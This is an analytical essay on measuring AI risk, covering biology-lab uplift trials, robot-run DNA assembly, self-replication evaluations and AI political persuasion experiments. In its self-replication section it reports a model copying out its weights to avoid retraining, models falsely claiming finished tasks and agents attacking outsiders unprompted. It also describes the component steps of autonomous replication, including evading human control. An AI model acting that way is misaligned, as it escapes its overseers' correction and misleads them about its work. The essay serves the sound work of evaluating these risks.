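Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning novices to do a laboratory task with or without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three with only the internet had succeeded.

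With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this favorable to AI about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference. The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice goes wrong. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use video and audio, repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should focus on recording how people use AI, because they will rarely have enough participants for firm statistical results.

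Active Site, a research organization, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together represented making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their misuse filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

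| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not significant) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance. They added the analysis in the last row afterwards because so few people finished the core tasks. It combines all five tasks in one statistical model and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped.

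The AI group did better more consistently on finer measures. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the AI group. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

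The main result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group, about 21 people, and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Four people in the AI group did. The forecasters overestimated novices in general, and they also expected AI to more than double the success rate.

### Where the advantage disappeared

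Novices gain a lot from AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. According to a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, the underlying success rates were low, at about 5% without models and 17% with them. (Their ratio is about 3.4, so the published multiplier must come from a different calculation.) Scale AI, which took part in the study, acknowledges that people would still have to turn such knowledge into action.

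The models alone often did better than the novices using them. So some of a model's ability goes unused before anyone enters a laboratory, because people don't ask for it or don't recognize a good answer. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in their trial, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of experiments. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. This conflicts with AISI's internal finding and suggests that more time with the models wouldn't have been enough by itself.

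The models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Participants began the DNA-assembly task by choosing materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill.

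But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

The reanalysis makes it less likely that poor laboratory skill explains the whole result. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. The reanalysis also finds that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. It's reasonable to expect these models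 to help more, but measuring how much would require another trial.

### What the trial settles

Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory. The evidence supports this for the models of mid-2025. Models of that generation had beaten experts on written tests, but people who used them finished the full laboratory sequence no more often than people with a search engine.

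The strongest objection is that the trial was too small. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%. A null result from 153 people therefore rules out only a large effect. At the top of the interval for the core tasks, AI would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, still well below the 27% that forecasters expected.

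Another objection is that a modest gain matters if the possible harm is enormous. If the other terms in the risk formula stay fixed, multiplying the chance of success by 1.42 raises expected harm by 42%. The interval around that estimate runs from a 26% reduction to a 162% increase, so it is consistent with either side's view. The trial also couldn't show whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers recruited and paid the participants.

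This affects how to judge precautions that companies based on written tests. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Novices in the trial could use Opus 4, and the result makes it less likely that the model has a very large effect on people like them. But it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, and Anthropic's threshold also covered people with more training.

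People also disagree about how long practical inexperience will hold an attacker back. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say a novice can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks but needs years to develop the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They warn against relying on attackers' lack of basic skills for security. The trial supports them on cell culture, which more than half of the internet group mastered without a teacher, although experts had expected it to be harder. It gives them less support on whole projects, because about 94% of participants hadn't finished the core tasks after up to 156 hours of work.

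### Judging whether the result carries over

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. On external validity, it advises researchers to state exactly which people, settings, treatments and outcomes their findings cover. On this view, a single trial is evidence only about the configuration it tested.

| | In Active Site's trial | In a real case of misuse |
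|---|---|---|
| People | Paid novices working alone | Could include trained biologists or a group |
| AI | Models of mid-2025, filters off | Newer models, possibly with filters on |
| Setting | An equipped laboratory with materials in stock | The attacker would have to arrange both |
| Time | Eight weeks, with no study at home | Could be much longer |
| Tasks | Separate steps, some of them simplified | A whole project |

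Some of these differences made success easier in the trial and others made it harder, but a change that helps everyone doesn't necessarily change how much AI adds. A stocked laboratory, for instance, helped both groups. It could still have hidden a benefit of AI, if models are good at helping people set up a laboratory, or an obstacle that AI can't remove. Who took part and which models they used probably matter more. Active Site's trial included no trained biologists, who may gain more from the same model because they can recognize a wrong answer, or less because they have less to learn.

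The trial does well on several of the other principles. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and blocked the internet group's access to AI. Four people in that group admitted to using it occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The guidelines advise keeping model versions fixed, but the researchers added new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in August, so the result reflects the use of a mix of models.

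The guidelines also recommend a *p*-value threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for claiming a new effect. The trial's best result for AI meets only the usual threshold. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (*p* = 0.025). This was also one of many comparisons, so it is better treated as something to test in the next trial than as an established benefit.

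None of these laboratory trials involved chemistry, so they don't show whether AISI's chemistry scores overstate practical help as much as the biology scores seem to.

### When a robot does the work

RAND could follow its hacking trial of novices by giving the same challenges to an AI agent working alone. In a laboratory, an agent also needs a machine to do the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a small test in which a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA-assembly procedure, and all three experiments worked. The model did better than it did in simulation, perhaps because the researchers let it correct its scripts until they had no programming errors.

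Three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The robot also performed only one standard procedure, in a laboratory that people had prepared. But the result shows that a lack of manual skill isn't a permanent barrier for every step. Where a robot can do the handling, a written test of the model's instructions comes much closer to testing the outcome, as it does in hacking.

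### Keeping trials up to date

Companies released four frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. In the METR post, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes testing each new model with quick benchmarks and running a laboratory trial about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than Righetti's figure for one leading biology benchmark. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so testing a second model at the same time would add little to it. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

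The proposal assumes that a company can respond to a worrying result. The company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts itself, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. Righetti accepts that this reasoning does not hold for releases that nobody can reverse. For an open-weight model, trial results that arrive six months after release are too late to change who has the model.

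## Self-replication and persuasion: testing parts of a harm

Researchers can have novices attempt a whole laboratory project with harmless materials, but they can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads, or try to swing an election to find out whether a chatbot could. For self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers, testers measure the separate skills involved or run a small version of the process on machines they control. For persuasion, they measure how a conversation changes the opinions of paid participants. Anyone using these results to predict real-world risk has to infer whether a system could carry out the whole process of self-replication, and whether the opinion changes seen in an experiment would affect how a population behaves in an election.

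### Splitting self-replication into skills

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations. AISI designed it by adapting fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to everything that would have to happen first. AISI concluded that a model would need to do four things:

- obtain its own weights, the parameters that make up the model
- obtain money or computing power
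- install itself on new machines
- keep its access to those machines and avoid coming back under human control

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote tasks for each part of self-replication, such as signing up for a cloud computing account, and used simulated banks and cloud providers where it could. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. AISI reported that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. It had posted no newer figure by late November 2026.

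AISI says the tasks are simplified and that the models it tested would be unlikely to replicate in real conditions. It designed the tests mainly to support the argument that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate. It doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could replicate.

Even the inability argument holds only if AISI has thought of every route. In its first results, every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, which AISI considered a significant barrier to using the financial system without human help. But a model that can break into someone else's computer doesn't need a bank account to rent one.

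### Why the scores don't multiply

AISI's highest scores in the third quarter of 2025 were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for installing a copy and 70% for keeping access. Their product, 22%, is not a reliable estimate of how often a model would replicate, because the four scores may come from different models and each is an average over several tasks, not the chance of getting past one step. Multiplying also assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated.

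Suppose a process has ten steps and an agent succeeds at each one in 90% of attempts.

| How the failures fall | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| The same attempts fail at every step | 90% |
| Failures are independent | 35% |
| Each step stops a different tenth of the attempts | 0% |

In general, if *pᵢ* is the success rate at step *i*, the chance of completing every step lies between these limits:

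max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *pᵢ*)) ≤ P(all steps) ≤ the lowest *pᵢ*

If AISI's four scores were one model's success rates at four steps, its rate of completing all four would be between 0% and 46%. The true rate would probably be above 0%, because the steps share causes of failure. An agent that handles its tools badly is likely to do so at every step, so its failures would tend to fall on the same attempts.

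An agent's real success rate can also fall outside these limits. In a component test, the agent starts with a clean record and everything it needs. In a full attempt, it has to work with whatever it produced earlier, so it may succeed less often at the later steps than it did in the tests. And if it finds a way around its weakest step, it can succeed more often overall than it did when tested on that step.

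### Running the whole process on a small scale

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps together. In the experiments at Palisade Research, an agent had to break into a prepared server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running.

| Model | Release | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 runs | 6% |
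| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, and counting those runs as failures would lower its rate to 15%. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model. Their runs therefore did not test whether they could steal their own weights from their developers.

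AISI doesn't name the two models that passed 60% on its component tests by summer 2025. But Opus 4 and GPT-5, both frontier models of that summer, almost never completed Palisade's process. The tasks and scaffolds differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with AISI's warning that good component scores don't guarantee that a model can complete the whole process.

Palisade's step-by-step records show how an average over components can hide a large change. Across the eight steps that Air and colleagues tracked, the average success rate rose from 86% for Opus 4.5 to 97% for Opus 4.6, while the rate of complete copies rose from 16% to 81%. Most of the improvement came from the last step, getting the copy to respond, where success rose from 23% to 85%. Each step's rate counts only the attempts that reached that step, so the rates multiply to give the overall rate.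 Tests that measure each component separately can't supply rates of this kind.

Some agents in the records took another route to full control of the machine. In one set of 114 runs, 107 gained full control, but only 90 completed the expected login step.

Palisade's servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defenses, and the researchers gave the agents its address. Each also had the expensive chips needed to run a large model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable, which they didn't test. Nobody tried to find and remove the copies, so the results provide little evidence about AISI's fourth ability, keeping access.

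A success rate per attempt also doesn't show whether copies would spread. For their number to grow, each copy has to make more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, and its copies succeeded in 9% and 6% of runs against the second and third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 suitable targets, on average, just to replace itself. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three machines, one after another, in under three hours without human help. This shows that a chain of copies is possible, but it doesn't show how long the chain would last once people started looking for it.

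### Ability and tendency

Palisade's researchers told every agent to replicate, so they measured ability rather than tendency. As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't mean a model would try.

That is reassuring only about the situations AISI has observed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The July 2026 incident, in which agents under test attacked outsiders without being told to, is another reason for caution, although AISI doesn't describe any self-replication in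 it.

Some RepliBench scores may also have been lower because models were unwilling to do the tasks. AISI saw models refuse to continue after noticing they were in a simulation, or claim to have finished a task they had never started.

A model that wouldn't replicate unprompted could still do so if a person told it to. Anyone can download the Qwen models and give them instructions like Palisade's. Even so, developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it, and Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds for one of its higher levels of safeguards.

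### AISI's persuasion experiments

Persuasion is easier to stage, because an experimenter can have a model talk to a real person and see whether that person's opinion changes. AISI researchers and academic colleagues did this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average agreement between people the model tried to persuade and a control group.

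The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
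| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The reply-picking method raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o, so a determined campaign wouldn't need the largest model.

Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, but a larger share of those claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

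In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length and gave the debaters extra coaching. AI was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity, so its influence extends beyond survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behavior.

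### From a paid conversation to an election

A 10-point effect doesn't mean that one voter in ten changes sides. If everyone's support for a policy rose from 70 to 80, nobody would have switched. Even large effects on individuals can also become small across a population:

average shift = share of voters reached × share who have a full conversation × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

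Suppose a campaign puts a chatbot in front of 20% of voters and a tenth of them have a full conversation with it. If those conversations initially shift opinion by an average of 10 points and 40% of that shift lasts, average opinion among all voters moves by 0.08 points (0.2 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.4). The campaign could hold the conversations just before the vote so that less of the effect fades, but it would still have to get people to talk to the chatbot.

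Participants in the *Science* experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could leave after two and still get paid, which suggests that people find these conversations engaging once they have started. But the participants had signed up for a paid survey, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would keep up such demanding discussions otherwise. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports a study by Zhongren Chen of Yale University and colleagues, who concluded that the difficulty of getting many people to engage with political chatbots substantially limits the chatbots' impact.

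Self-selection could change how much a chatbot persuades people as well as how many it reaches. People who choose to argue about politics with a chatbot may hold firmer views than survey participants, or may already agree with it. Voters also hear opposing arguments. If two campaigns used similarly persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out, and any remaining advantage would go to the campaign with the better model or the wider reach.

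A company that quietly biased a popular chatbot wouldn't have to recruit people to talk to it. In AISI's survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. If a biased chatbot had the same lasting effect of 4 points on all of that 13%, average opinion among eligible voters would move by about 0.5 points, which could decide a very close vote.

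Field evidence suggests the real effect would be smaller. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that tested hidden persuasion over a much longer period than a single survey conversation. It argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. It also acknowledges that they could understate the danger, because a real chatbot can repeat its message for weeks. The result is evidence against a large effect from such repetition, but it comes from one experiment. Even an average shift too small to matter to any one person could matter in a close election.

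### How testers could reduce the uncertainty

To predict either harm better, testers need longer replication trials in which defenders hunt for the copies, and more field experiments with chatbots that people use by choice. Adding component tasks to RepliBench wouldn't show how often an agent could complete them in sequence, and recruiting another 77,000 paid participants wouldn't show how many people would talk to a political chatbot at home.

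Self-replication and persuasion also call for different measurements. A single agent that copied itself and evaded attempts to remove it could cause serious trouble, so even a rare success in a realistic trial would matter. It is not unusual for a chatbot to change one person's mind, and its effect on an election depends on a small average shift across millions of people. Measuring that shift takes a very large field experiment.
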